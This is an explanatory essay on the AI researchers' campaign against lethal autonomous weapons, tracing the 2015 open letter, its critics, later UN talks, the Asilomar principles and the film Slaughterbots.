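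Some of the disagreement came from people picturing different machines. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, observed after the April 2015 Geneva meeting that some participants were picturing missiles with better targeting and a wider search area, while others were picturing machines that think at a human level. Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, seems to have been picturing something closer to the second kind. He told the news agency AFP, in *No sci-fi joke* (2015), that Hawking thought a robot apocalypse was close, but that "we are far from making killer military robots".

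Later events support the drafters' argument. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer with government ties unveiled the Kargu, a small armed multicopter. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that found Kargus took part in attacks on retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. He interprets these attacks as autonomous, though the phrase he quotes, "hunted down and remotely engaged", leaves open whether a person chose the targets. Either way, the hardware the drafters described was on sale within about two years.

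The letter was less careful in stating that people had described autonomous weapons as the "third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms", without saying who had. As Ganascia and his colleagues noted, gunpowder and nuclear bombs gave armies far more firepower, which autonomy does not. They thought the bow or the musket was a better comparison, because autonomy increases the distance between soldier and target. That comparison misses Russell's worry that, if no weapon needs an operator, a few people could launch a million small ones at once.

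### Would one country start a race?

The letter claimed that if any major military power "pushes ahead", a global arms race is "virtually inevitable", but it did not explain why. Later that year, Goose argued that once one nation has the weapons, others may feel they must get them too, to defend themselves and avoid falling behind. This is the ordinary logic of arms races, and even the letter's French and American critics thought its prediction probable.

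The drafters also assumed that the arms race had not begun, since they asked humanity to choose between starting it and preventing it. Moshe Vardi, then editor of Communications of the ACM, disagreed in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that computing had been changing warfare since the 1991 Gulf War and that he did not see how AI could be exempt. Goose's account of the April talks gives the drafters narrower support, since no government there said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, although the United States and Israel explicitly kept the option open.

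Both can be right, because a race in military AI is much broader than a race in weapons that choose their own targets. The letter uses "AI weapons", "AI arms race" and "autonomous weapons" interchangeably. A missile that uses AI to plan its route is an AI weapon, but it is not autonomous in the letter's sense if a person picked the target. Governments could therefore obey the ban and still race to build AI for surveillance, planning and target recognition.

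Russell wrote that by 2022 more than a dozen nations were developing highly capable autonomous weapons. That looks like the race the letter predicted. But the Kargu came from Turkey, which is not a country people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI arms race. A middle-sized country could build one before any superpower did, which suggests that low cost mattered at least as much as rivalry between the largest armies.

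### Would they become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?

The letter compared autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov, the cheap rifle that guerrillas and militias use all over the world. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't require expensive or hard-to-obtain materials, so the letter predicted that every significant army would mass-produce them and that some would reach the black market. Warlords could then use them for ethnic cleansing, and dictators could use them to control their people. Russell told Business Insider that he was thinking of civil wars as much as wars between countries. Roff added that people could build crude versions quite easily and that these would spread as small arms do.

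Ganascia and his colleagues thought this contradicted the claim about an arms race. If only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, poor countries and terrorists will not get them soon, just as the nuclear arms race left only a few countries with the bomb. If the weapons are cheap, the major powers have no special role in starting an arms race.

The contradiction is not very deep, because a weapon can be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, especially when much of the development goes into software. The Kalashnikov itself began as a state project. The critics conceded that others might find some weapons easier to replicate once the technology existed. They also noted that the commercial technology industry was by then ahead of the military one, which makes cheap copies more likely.

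The letter's critics had a better point about the word "ideal". The drafters called the weapons ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and "selectively killing a particular ethnic group", without explaining how a machine would recognise a person's ethnicity. American records of drone strikes show how hard it is to identify the right individual, even with a large intelligence service. The drafters could have argued more simply that a ruler who wants a massacre needs many people willing to carry it out, and some may refuse or talk. Weapons that select their own targets remove that obstacle, even if they select badly.

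The signatories disagreed about who posed the danger. Mark Gubrud, who taught peace and defence studies at the University of North Carolina, signed because he feared a new Cold War between the superpowers. He dismissed the threat from small actors as "James Bond cartoon fantasies", although that threat takes up much of the letter's longest paragraph.

### Chemists, biologists and the good name of AI

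The letter's third paragraph compares AI researchers with other scientists. It says that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and have broadly supported the treaties against them, and that most physicists supported the treaties against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. It argues by analogy that most AI researchers do not want to build AI weapons and do not want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so.

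The letter gets history wrong if it implies that scientists stayed out of weapons work. As Ganascia and his colleagues pointed out, German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and many great physicists worked on nuclear weapons. Ganascia and his colleagues credited the ban on chemical weapons to public horror at how armies had used them. The letter's drafters wrote about what scientists think now, so this history does not refute their claim. But it weakens the suggestion that a profession's distaste keeps weapons from being built.

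Russell later gave a better example. He wrote that in 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that perfected biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that such weapons would make the United States less safe and gave them up in 1969, and a treaty followed. This case, in which a government eventually acted on scientists' argument that a weapon would be cheap, is the closest precedent for what the 2015 letter was meant to achieve, but the letter doesn't mention it.

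Peter Asaro, the philosopher who had helped found the robot-arms-control committee, chose a different precedent in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). His was the warning about nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued ten years after Hiroshima. The AI researchers were trying to act before autonomous weapons caused a comparable disaster.

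The drafters also warned of "a major public backlash against AI" that would cost society the benefits of the technology. Russell had already told the diplomats in April that the prospect of autonomous weapons was beginning to damage the field's reputation. This concern gave researchers a reason to sign that was unrelated to superintelligence or the laws of war, and it suited people like Bengio, who already worried about public hostility. But a government that thinks it needs the weapons has little reason to care whether they damage the field's reputation.

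### What exactly would the ban cover?

The letter ends by calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Both "offensive" and "beyond meaningful human control" limit the ban, but the letter defines neither.

Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had supported the Campaign in its early days, published *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015) two days after the letter. He argued that the Australian navy's guns for shooting down incoming missiles already fit the letter's definition and that nobody objected to them. Walsh replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015) that the guns were defensive and that the signatories did not object to defensive weapons.

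That answer works for a ship's gun, but another example in Walsh's article raises a problem for it. Galliott had also claimed that no robot can kill without human intervention, because people design robots and commanders send them out. To refute him, Walsh cited a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North. In its automatic mode, by his account, it kills anyone within four kilometres who does not unambiguously surrender. A gun that guards a border is defensive in any ordinary sense, so the letter seems to permit Walsh's example of a machine that kills without human intervention.

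Russell would prohibit only weapons that target people, so his rule allows the ship's gun but not the sentry gun. That is probably closer to what most signatories wanted, but it has its own hard cases. Popular Science's writer imagined a swarm, built only to destroy other drones, that finds its targets hovering over a crowd and attacks at once, killing people below.

The phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 had coined, caused a different problem. If autonomous weapons act without human intervention, it is hard to see how any could be under such control, and then the phrase adds nothing to the ban. If some can be, for instance because a commander confines the weapon to a small area for a short time, the ban is narrower than the letter's opening definition suggests. Roff, whose $104,000 FLI grant was for working out what the phrase should mean, told Popular Science that everyone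 liked how it sounded and asked, "but what does it mean?"

Walsh defended the letter's vagueness as a negotiating tactic. He said diplomats always bargain at the last minute, and the drafters had left them room to do so by not being precise. He admitted that one could argue autonomous weapons already existed, since "fire and forget" missiles sound a lot like them. Vardi thought the problem was more than tactical. In *The Terminator*, he pointed out, a computer network called Skynet chooses the robot's victim, so the robot is not autonomous by the letter's definition.

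Vagueness can also help governments that don't want a treaty. Russell later told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain defined "autonomous weapon" so narrowly that its promise never to build one ruled out only "weapons that may never exist".

In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house, where they considered a more precise rule that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would rule out small weapons for killing people but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. The model was an 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell thought the rule was better than nothing but worried that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. It would, however, have covered the cheap weapons that most of the 2015 letter is about, which the letter's word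 "offensive" does not single out.

### Would robots kill fewer civilians?

The letter gave half a sentence to the best-known argument for autonomous weapons, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that owns them. It added that this makes it easier to go to war, then turned to the arms race. One critic complained that the signatories were trying to end the debate rather than start one (quoted in *An open letter*, 2019). Russell replied that there had been plenty of debate but that AI and robotics researchers had been "mostly blissfully ignorant" of it.

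Ackerman (2015) made the most forceful case for the weapons. Evan Ackerman, who covers robotics for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, had already argued against a ban when Human Rights Watch proposed one. He thought robots would soon be at least as good as soldiers at recognising an enemy, because soldiers follow rules that a machine can check, such as whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it at you or has fired it. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars. If a car is even 5 per cent more likely than a human driver to keep you safe, he argued, you should let it drive, and if armed robots could reduce casualties, perhaps we have a duty to develop them. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes the argument at length.

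Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, held a more cautious version of this view. In the university's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015), he said he was not averse to a ban but that research should continue for now, because such systems might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

Ackerman's questions suit a soldier at a checkpoint, where someone may be about to shoot. They are of little use for the letter's example, a quadcopter sent to find and kill people who fit a description. The comparison with cars has a similar weakness. Car buyers want their cars to avoid pedestrians, but some buyers of autonomous weapons will want to kill civilians, and a machine that follows instructions will help them.

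Even a well-behaved robot might not make war less deadly. Russell argued, as he had in Geneva, that casualties could rise if more people used the weapons more often. He also scorned the idea that robot armies would fight in place of people, since by that reasoning countries could settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. He thought wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. Ackerman's reply to the general point that safer weapons encourage war was that this has been true since someone first threw a rock instead of walking up and throwing a punch. He was right that the worry is old, but that doesn't show that autonomous weapons would make no difference.

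The letter also hints at a middle course when it says that AI can make battlefields safer "without creating new tools for killing people". If software can tell soldiers from civilians, it can advise a person who still decides whether to fire. Walsh gave the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacker. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* made the same suggestion in reply to Ackerman. Advisory software would provide much of the benefit Ackerman wanted, except where a person would be too slow to decide.

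### Would a ban work?

Ackerman's other argument was that nobody can stop these weapons from existing. Companies have good reason to make quadcopters that fly further and carry more, and armies want the same things. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who sympathised with the ban, told Gizmodo that it was "a short hop from innocent research to weaponization". Walsh agreed about the technology, writing that a few lines of code would turn a self-driving car into a weapon and that a ban would not stop terrorists.

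Walsh expected a ban to stigmatize the weapons, so that companies would not sell them, regular armies would be unlikely to use them, and terrorists would have to build their own. He cited the ban on blinding lasers, which came into force in 1998. The United States and China had both developed these lasers, but no arms company sells them, although eye surgeons use much the same technology. Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless" and told readers to ask anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. Walsh replied that 46 million mines had been destroyed since the treaty against them, and that stigma limits the use even of weapons that some governments refuse to give up.

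Past weapons bans have had mixed results. The Cipher Brief lists some that failed, including a pope's twelfth-century attempt to outlaw the crossbow and early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aircraft, and others that have largely held, including those on blinding lasers, land mines and chemical weapons. Autonomous weapons resemble both groups in some ways, but an article in Communications of the ACM observed that many people find some uses of them morally acceptable, above all sparing their own soldiers, which is not true of most weapons that governments have banned. Militaries would also find blinding lasers easier to give up than a machine that reacts faster than any human opponent.

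If one country's decision is enough to set off an arms race, as the letter claims, a ban has to bind every major power, and each must be able to trust that the others are complying. The letter does not mention inspection or enforcement. An armed drone may look the same whether or not a person has to approve its targets, since the difference can lie in the software. In IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath, a Canadian robotics company that supports a ban, said he knew of no feature that an outsider could easily check to tell a fully autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one.

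Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Russell, Walsh and Tegmark wrote a joint response, which Tegmark (2015) announced in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, thanking Wallace for arguing in public. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who signed the letter, raised a similar worry two years later. She said a ban might stop countries like hers from developing defensive robots and leave them exposed to anyone who ignored it. The exemption for defensive weapons is meant to address this worry, but it helps only if governments can agree on which weapons are defensive.

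The drafters also did not consider some alternatives to a total ban. Galliott wanted regulation, modelled on existing laws that confine naval guns to narrow circumstances. Goose answered that armies would be tempted to exceed such limits in the heat of battle, and that the weapons would spread once they were legitimate. Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, proposes non-proliferation, because the major powers will not agree to give up important military technology. If the main danger is that warlords and terrorists get the weapons, keeping them within a small group of states might be enough. To justify a total ban, the drafters also needed to argue that the major powers' own arsenals are intolerable, or that weapons this cheap will always spread beyond those states.

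The Pentagon's 2012 directive subjects autonomous weapons to senior review but does not forbid them, and the Americans had said in Geneva that they were not ruling them out. Some people misread the directive as an existing ban. Ganascia and his colleagues treated it as a ten-year moratorium, and Walsh listed the Department of Defense among those who supported a ban "for the time being".

### What the letter leaves out

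The letter almost entirely omits the Campaign's main arguments. It does not discuss whether a machine can obey the laws of war, who is responsible when it kills the wrong person, or whether letting it decide to kill is an affront to human dignity. Asaro raised all three in his Scientific American essay a week later. Their absence fits Russell's view that the Campaign had made a mistake by stressing accidental deaths. It leaves the letter with an argument about international security, which, unlike the moral objection, could fail if the weapons turned out to be expensive or easy to defend against.

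The letter also does not mention superintelligence or extinction. In April Russell had asked diplomats whether it was wise to arm AI when nobody knew how to control it in the long run, but the letter does not raise that question. It says only that a military AI arms race "would not be beneficial for humanity", which is mild for a letter hosted by an institute that exists to prevent catastrophes. In August Walsh wrote more bluntly that the endpoint of such a race would be disastrous for humanity, but he too meant swarms of armed quadcopters.

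Many readers still read superintelligence into the letter. Galliott thought the signatories really feared sentient robots, which he believed would never exist, and Walsh pointed out that the letter does not discuss sentience. George Dvorsky, who signed the letter and defended it on Gizmodo, took "beyond meaningful human control" to cover a future in which rival AI systems, smarter than people, try to outwit each other while humans only watch. He said he and the other signatories wanted to avoid exactly this outcome, though LeCun and Bengio probably did not sign for that reason.

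The celebrity signatures encouraged this reading, since Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had all recently warned about AI in general. Kaplan wrote in *Robot Weapons* (New York Times, 2015) that the letter tapped into a growing fear that AI could escape human control. The drafters had hoped to protect their field from a public backlash, but Kaplan noted that much of the online coverage used stills from the *Terminator* films.

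## What did the alliance do between the letter and the UN talks of November 2017?

After July 2015, Russell, Walsh and FLI took the case against autonomous weapons to arms makers, governments and company founders, often alongside the Campaign. They won some prominent supporters but persuaded few governments. The one clear diplomatic advance came in December 2016, when CCW members agreed to move from informal expert meetings to formal talks. It is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed to this.

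### Davos, January 2016

On 21 January 2016 the World Economic Forum held a televised debate on robots in war at its annual meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Its programme, *What If* (2016), lists Russell as a speaker, along with Angela Kane, until recently the UN's disarmament chief, and Alan Winfield, a British professor of robot ethics. The fourth guest was Sir Roger Carr, chairman of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems.

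Russell asked the audience to picture tens of millions of small armed aircraft sent to kill every man of a certain age in a certain city. According to an account in The Conversation, he said a project with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project could produce such a swarm in 18 to 24 months.

Russell (2016) had already set out the reasoning in *Robots in war*, an article for the forum. It called a weapon scalable if its owner can do more harm just by having more of it. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, which takes nearly a whole state, whereas a million autonomous weapons need only a few people to acquire and program them. The open letter had compared autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs without noting this difference.

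Russell also answered Ronald Arkin's argument that robots might spare civilians. He wrote that it is inconsistent to claim both that trained soldiers obey the laws of war so badly that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists obey them so well that they would never misuse a robot. Arkin did not need the second claim, since he could say that dictators would ignore a ban anyway. Russell's claim that the Pentagon's 2012 directive prohibits machines from selecting human targets was weaker, since the directive only requires senior review.

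At Davos, Russell said openly that strategic arguments, not ethical ones, would "win the day" (Sailhan, 2016, *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum*, AFP), a conclusion he had reached before Geneva. Carr, the arms manufacturer on the panel, was more receptive to the Campaign's moral argument than to the strategic one Russell had designed for governments. He called Russell's swarm "extreme", but he agreed that machines should not decide whom to kill, because they would be "devoid of responsibility" and have "no sense of emotion or mercy".

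How much Carr conceded is less certain. Six years later, Russell recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that Carr had called delegating such decisions "fundamentally wrong" and pledged that his company would never allow it. Reports from the time are more qualified. Carr also said that his role was to build equipment to governments' specifications, and The Conversation's writer noted that BAE's experimental Taranis, a remotely piloted stealth aircraft, could plausibly become autonomous if the British government asked for it.

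Carr wanted an "umbilical" link through which a person decides when to deploy a weapon and can stop it. A weapon supervised in this way may still pick its own targets. The Conversation article interpreted Carr as objecting to machines that make up their own rules about whom to fight. If so, his objection did not clearly cover Russell's swarm, which would follow rules that a person had written.

### Washington, London and the CCW

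Russell also led a delegation of scientists to the White House. He mentions the visit in one clause of his account, without giving a date or result, as part of the conventional lobbying that proved "not enough". Not all American officers were hostile. In 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. At the end of that year, though, American policy still rested on the 2012 directive, and the United States had not joined the call for a ban.

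In 2016 researchers wrote to the British government asking it to consider a ban. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, refused, replying that fully autonomous systems did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". According to evidence from Russell that the UK Parliament published, Fallon added that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". He thus treated the lack of a definition, which Walsh had defended as leaving room to bargain, as a reason not to start negotiating.

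The CCW moved a little faster. It held a third informal meeting on 11–15 April 2016, and Wareham (2016), the Campaign's coordinator, reported what each government had contributed. That December, at a conference to review the treaty, 123 states agreed unanimously to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Nineteen of them already wanted a ban.

Walsh gave the 2015 letter some of the credit, saying in a press release the following August that it had "helped push this issue up the agenda". Human Rights Watch, in a report written before the December conference, instead credited the Campaign with spurring the CCW's members to act. Both were praising their own side's work, and Walsh did not name a government that the letter had persuaded. The CCW had also held two of its three informal meetings before the letter came out. Thousands of signatures from the field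 probably made it harder for diplomats to call the subject science fiction, but the talks might well have become formal without them.

### The Asilomar principle on arms races

In January 2017 FLI held a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar, in California. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or sat on panels, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and Bostrom's institute in Oxford also sent people.

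The organisers of the Asilomar conference wanted to know whether the AI community agreed on how to manage the technology. They collected proposals from existing reports, condensed them into a list, and surveyed the participants before the conference. Small groups then rewrote the list at the conference, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle, and everyone voted on each version. The 23 principles that were kept had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). FLI had chosen whom to invite, so the figure measures agreement among the participants, not across the whole field.

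The eighteenth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It is the last item under "Ethics and Values", after principles on safety, privacy, shared prosperity and human control. The next section, "Longer-term Issues", has five principles on how capable AI might become, catastrophic and existential risks, systems that improve or copy themselves, and superintelligence, which people should develop only "for the benefit of all humanity".

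FLI therefore put the weapons right beside superintelligence but kept them among the near-term issues, as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had done in the research agenda of 2015. The same people endorsed both kinds of principle, which shows that they saw no conflict between the two concerns, but not that they thought one led to the other.

The principle's wording is much weaker than the 2015 letter's. It mentions neither a ban nor a treaty, and it does not say who should do what. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), an article on FLI's website, collected comments on this from some of the people who had agreed to the principle. Bart Selman pointed out that whether a race can be avoided is a different question from whether it should be. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, complained that the principle had no "operational form". He said that an arms race takes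 at least two parties, and each can deny that it is racing while it makes its weapons more accurate.

They also disagreed about what to fear, so any principle that all three could accept had to be fairly empty. Walsh worried about "stupid AI", meaning weapons that could not tell soldiers from civilians but that armies would soon deploy anyway. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that an AI arms race would probably lead to an existential catastrophe, though he did not explain how. Weld was far more afraid of a terrorist programming an AI system to kill all Americans than of a system deciding to do so by itself.

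FLI treated competition between AI developers separately from weapons. Under the fifth principle, teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and Conn stresses in the article that the eighteenth is only about weapons. The fifth is more relevant to someone worried about superintelligence.

The Asilomar principles had no visible effect on the CCW. The California legislature, which has no role in negotiating arms treaties, gave them their best-known official endorsement in 2018.

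### The founders' letter, August 2017

The new expert group was to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 21 August 2017. The UN cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions, and moved the start of the talks to November. On 21 August, Walsh released a second open letter he had organised at the opening of IJCAI in Melbourne, part of the conference series where he had presented the first.

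According to the press release, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries signed the letter, and Walsh had 137 names by November. The signatories included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, who had founded a company in Montreal. Russell signed as founder of a small firm called Bayesian Logic. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath signed first. Clearpath had until then been the only company to formally call for a ban, so the letter was the first time companies in the field had taken a joint position.

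The list of signatories is limited evidence of what industry thought. Two Chinese and two Russian robot makers had signed by August, which is notable given how their governments behaved at the CCW. But most of the firms were small, and no founder of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Facebook appears in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' copy of the letter, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). Founders also signed as individuals, so their companies were not obliged to turn down military work.

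The founders did not use the word "ban" or the phrase "meaningful human control", both of which the researchers had included in their demand in the 2015 letter. They thanked the CCW's member states for setting up the expert group, praised its Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, and offered technical advice from their engineers. They asked governments to work hard at "finding means to prevent an arms race", to protect civilians, and to avoid the destabilising effects of the technology.

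The founders described the danger as darkly as before. They warned that the weapons would allow war at a greater scale than ever and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", and that despots or terrorists might use them against innocent people. They also warned about hackers, whom the 2015 letter had not mentioned, and said that Pandora's box, once opened, would be hard to close.

Most readers thought the founders wanted a ban, because Walsh's press release said so and newspapers copied it. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter itself was "more circumspect". That caution probably helped, because a company that sells to armies, or may want to, could more easily sign a request for governments to find a solution than a call for a ban, and a body that works by consensus could receive the letter without anyone having to object. A government could also agree with every sentence of the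 letter and still oppose a treaty.

The founders could sign together because their letter mentioned only autonomous weapons. In the press release, Gariepy said these weapons were on the verge of development, unlike other possible forms of AI that remained "in the realm of science fiction". Some of his fellow signatories took superintelligence very seriously, including Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist whose work had influenced Bostrom.

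The UN had already set the new date for the talks, and the letter did not bring them forward. The founders urged governments to "double their efforts" when they met.

### Letters to two prime ministers

In early November, just before the Geneva meeting, researchers in Canada and Australia wrote to their own governments. Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) addressed *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* to Justin Trudeau. Ian Kerr, a law professor in Ottawa, coordinated the letter and wrote it with four leading AI researchers: Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. The Independent counted 216 signatures when the letter came out, and the number later passed 650. Walsh organised the Australian letter to Malcolm Turnbull, which 122 academics signed.

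These letters were blunter than the founders'. They called on each government to back a ban at the CCW and to work with other states on a new international agreement. Both also returned to the Campaign's moral case, stating that weapons that remove meaningful human control sit "on the wrong side of a clear moral line". Much of the change is probably due to the audience. A prime minister can announce a national position without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree, so there was less reason to be tactful.

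The Canadians and Australians each chose arguments that suited their own country. The Canadians reminded Trudeau that the treaty against landmines is named after Ottawa, where an earlier government had started the process, and that he was spending heavily on AI research. The Australians mentioned their country's new seat on the UN Human Rights Council, according to UNSW (2017), Walsh's university. Human Rights Watch then invited Walsh to speak in Geneva. Few AI researchers had any connection with the Campaign three years earlier, but Walsh was now organising petitions and speaking at its events.

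Each group asked its government to become the 20th to call for a ban. Neither government did so at the November meeting. According to Russell, by 2022 Australia was giving some support to the American and Russian position that a ban is unnecessary.

### What the November meeting decided

The Group of Governmental Experts finally met on 13–17 November 2017. At an event the Campaign hosted on the first day, Russell showed the diplomats *Slaughterbots*, FLI's new film about swarms of tiny killer drones. At the end of the week the governments adopted a report calling for more discussion, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Common Dreams, an American news site sympathetic to the Campaign, reported that the campaigners were disappointed with the report but pleased that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda had backed a ban, bringing the total to 22 states.

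Russell was more cheerful. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he called the agreement to continue in 2018 "a small victory", since any state could have blocked it. He was also encouraged that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had made a statement in favour of a ban. France and Germany had proposed a compromise, a political declaration, not legally binding, that people must keep meaningful control over lethal attacks. They hoped it would keep reluctant governments in the talks, but Russell did not think it had gained much momentum.

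Russell named Russia as the government most likely to obstruct the process. Its diplomats said they feared that a treaty would restrict peaceful uses of AI. Russell called this "kind of nonsense", because the treaty against biological weapons had not stopped research in biology. But in the same interview he said that treaty was weak because it lacked verification and duties for industry, and he wanted drone companies to check their customers and report large orders, as chemical companies do. His comparison leaves out that the treaty he wanted would have placed some burden on civilian business, though hardly enough to hold back AI.

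Russell thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not. He thought governments might first accept something weaker, such as an informal moratorium or a ban only on weapons that target people.

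## What did the film Slaughterbots claim, and was it right?

*Slaughterbots*, the film Russell showed to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017, made two forecasts. The first was that engineers would soon be able to build tiny flying machines that find and kill particular people. The second was that, because the machines need no pilots, anyone who bought enough of them would own a weapon of mass destruction. Events have mostly supported the first forecast, although the autonomous drones that have since appeared in Ukraine are larger and cruder than the ones in the film. The second remains untested, and critics have found real weaknesses in the guesses about price, defence and shelter on which it depends.

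### Why Russell wanted a film

Russell thought he and his allies were failing to explain the danger to the public and to the soldiers and diplomats who would decide about it. As an example, he told Crowder about a very senior Defense Department official who had said "with a straight face" that he had consulted his experts and could rule out autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell decided that if this man had no idea what he and his allies were talking about, probably nobody else did either.

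Russell was asking about cheap weapons that do exactly what their owners want, but the official replied about machines that turn on their owners, a concern from the existential-risk debate. The mistake was easy to make, since press coverage of the 2015 letter had featured its celebrity signatories and Terminator stills. The weapons campaign's alliance with the existential-risk community had brought it attention but also some confusion. FLI paid for the film, but it leaves out superintelligence entirely, and nothing in it malfunctions or rebels.

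Russell wrote a one-page outline and then happened to meet people from Space Digital, a British film and effects company. Matt Wood wrote the script and Stewart Sugg directed. By Russell's account, not much of his outline survived. The company came up with the idea of opening with a sales presentation. FLI funded the film once everyone had roughly agreed on the script. The drones are all computer-generated, including the one in an actor's hand. The crew filmed the scenes of armed police in deserted streets in Edinburgh because it could find empty streets there on a Sunday morning.

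Russell's group had been calling the machines drones, which upset American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into treaty talks. The group drew up ten or fifteen other names. Russell thinks the production team came up with "slaughterbots".

### The sales pitch and the killings

The film lasts just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, the chief executive of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm. It recognises faces, evades capture and kills a mannequin with a small explosive charge. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that $25 million buys enough of these drones to kill half a city. In the other storyline, attackers use the same drones against members of the US Congress and against student activists in several countries, and nobody can find out who sent them.

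Russell then speaks to the viewer for about forty seconds. He says the film shows what happens when people combine and miniaturise existing technologies, and that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom". He also says that AI could do a great deal of good, even in defence. Crowder asked whether he meant robot soldiers that behave better than human ones. Russell said he was thinking instead of intelligence analysis, logistics and missile defence, for which the Pentagon had used AI for years.

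The film's two storylines support different conclusions, and much of the later argument went wrong because people responded to one conclusion while their opponents were defending the other. The salesman's pitch is about killing on the scale of a nuclear bomb, which would take a government or a very rich buyer. The attacks on politicians and students are about assassination and terror, where the numbers are small and the main advantage is that nobody gets caught. When CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced the film in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), it mentioned only assassinations and terrorist attacks, although Russell himself always said the point was mass destruction.

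### How people received it

The film came out on 12 November 2017, a day before Russell showed it in Geneva, and had more than two million views by Christmas. In *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), a press release for a second film, the Future of Life Institute reported over 70 million views and awards at Cannes for the first. A CNN writer called *Slaughterbots* perhaps the most nightmarish film of the year. He noticed that campaigners who had written about "armed quadcopters" in 2015 were now warning of slaughterbots, and he thought the debate had turned sensational.

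According to Russell, picture editors gradually began to use stills from the film instead of images of Terminators, an effect he had not planned. Many of his colleagues in AI believed the chief executive's presentation was real, which he took as a sign of how close the technology was. Good acting may also have helped convince them, but they knew what software could do, and they did not find the machine on the stage absurd.

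The Russian ambassador to the talks angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist "for another 25 or 30 years". Human Rights Watch had once given a similar figure, but it wanted governments to use that time to agree on a ban.

Some critics objected to the tone of the film, which was partly meant to frighten viewers. Peter Lee, who taught politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, wrote in The Conversation's *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?* that he found the film "utterly terrifying" and thought such an active imagination risked causing panic and distress.

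### As much death as you want

Russell explained the argument about mass destruction to Crowder by comparing autonomous weapons to Google. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one, and it can serve more people by buying more computers. Russell argued that once software made the decision to kill, the weapons' owner could likewise have "as much death as you want" by buying more hardware. He had made the same point at Davos, using rifles as his example.

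Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, later used this idea to define a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths with hardly any organisation behind them. Guns, tanks and aircraft do not meet this definition, because the number of deaths they cause rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. Nuclear bombs meet it, and so would a large enough stock of small autonomous weapons.

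Russell thinks the small machines are in some ways worse than nuclear weapons. A swarm leaves no radioactive crater and does not damage valuable property. Its owner could aim it at one group, and could kill ten people or a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. Aguirre added that an attacker who can choose his victims will find it easier to tell himself that they deserve it, but he accepted that a decent army could use the same ability to spare children and the wounded.

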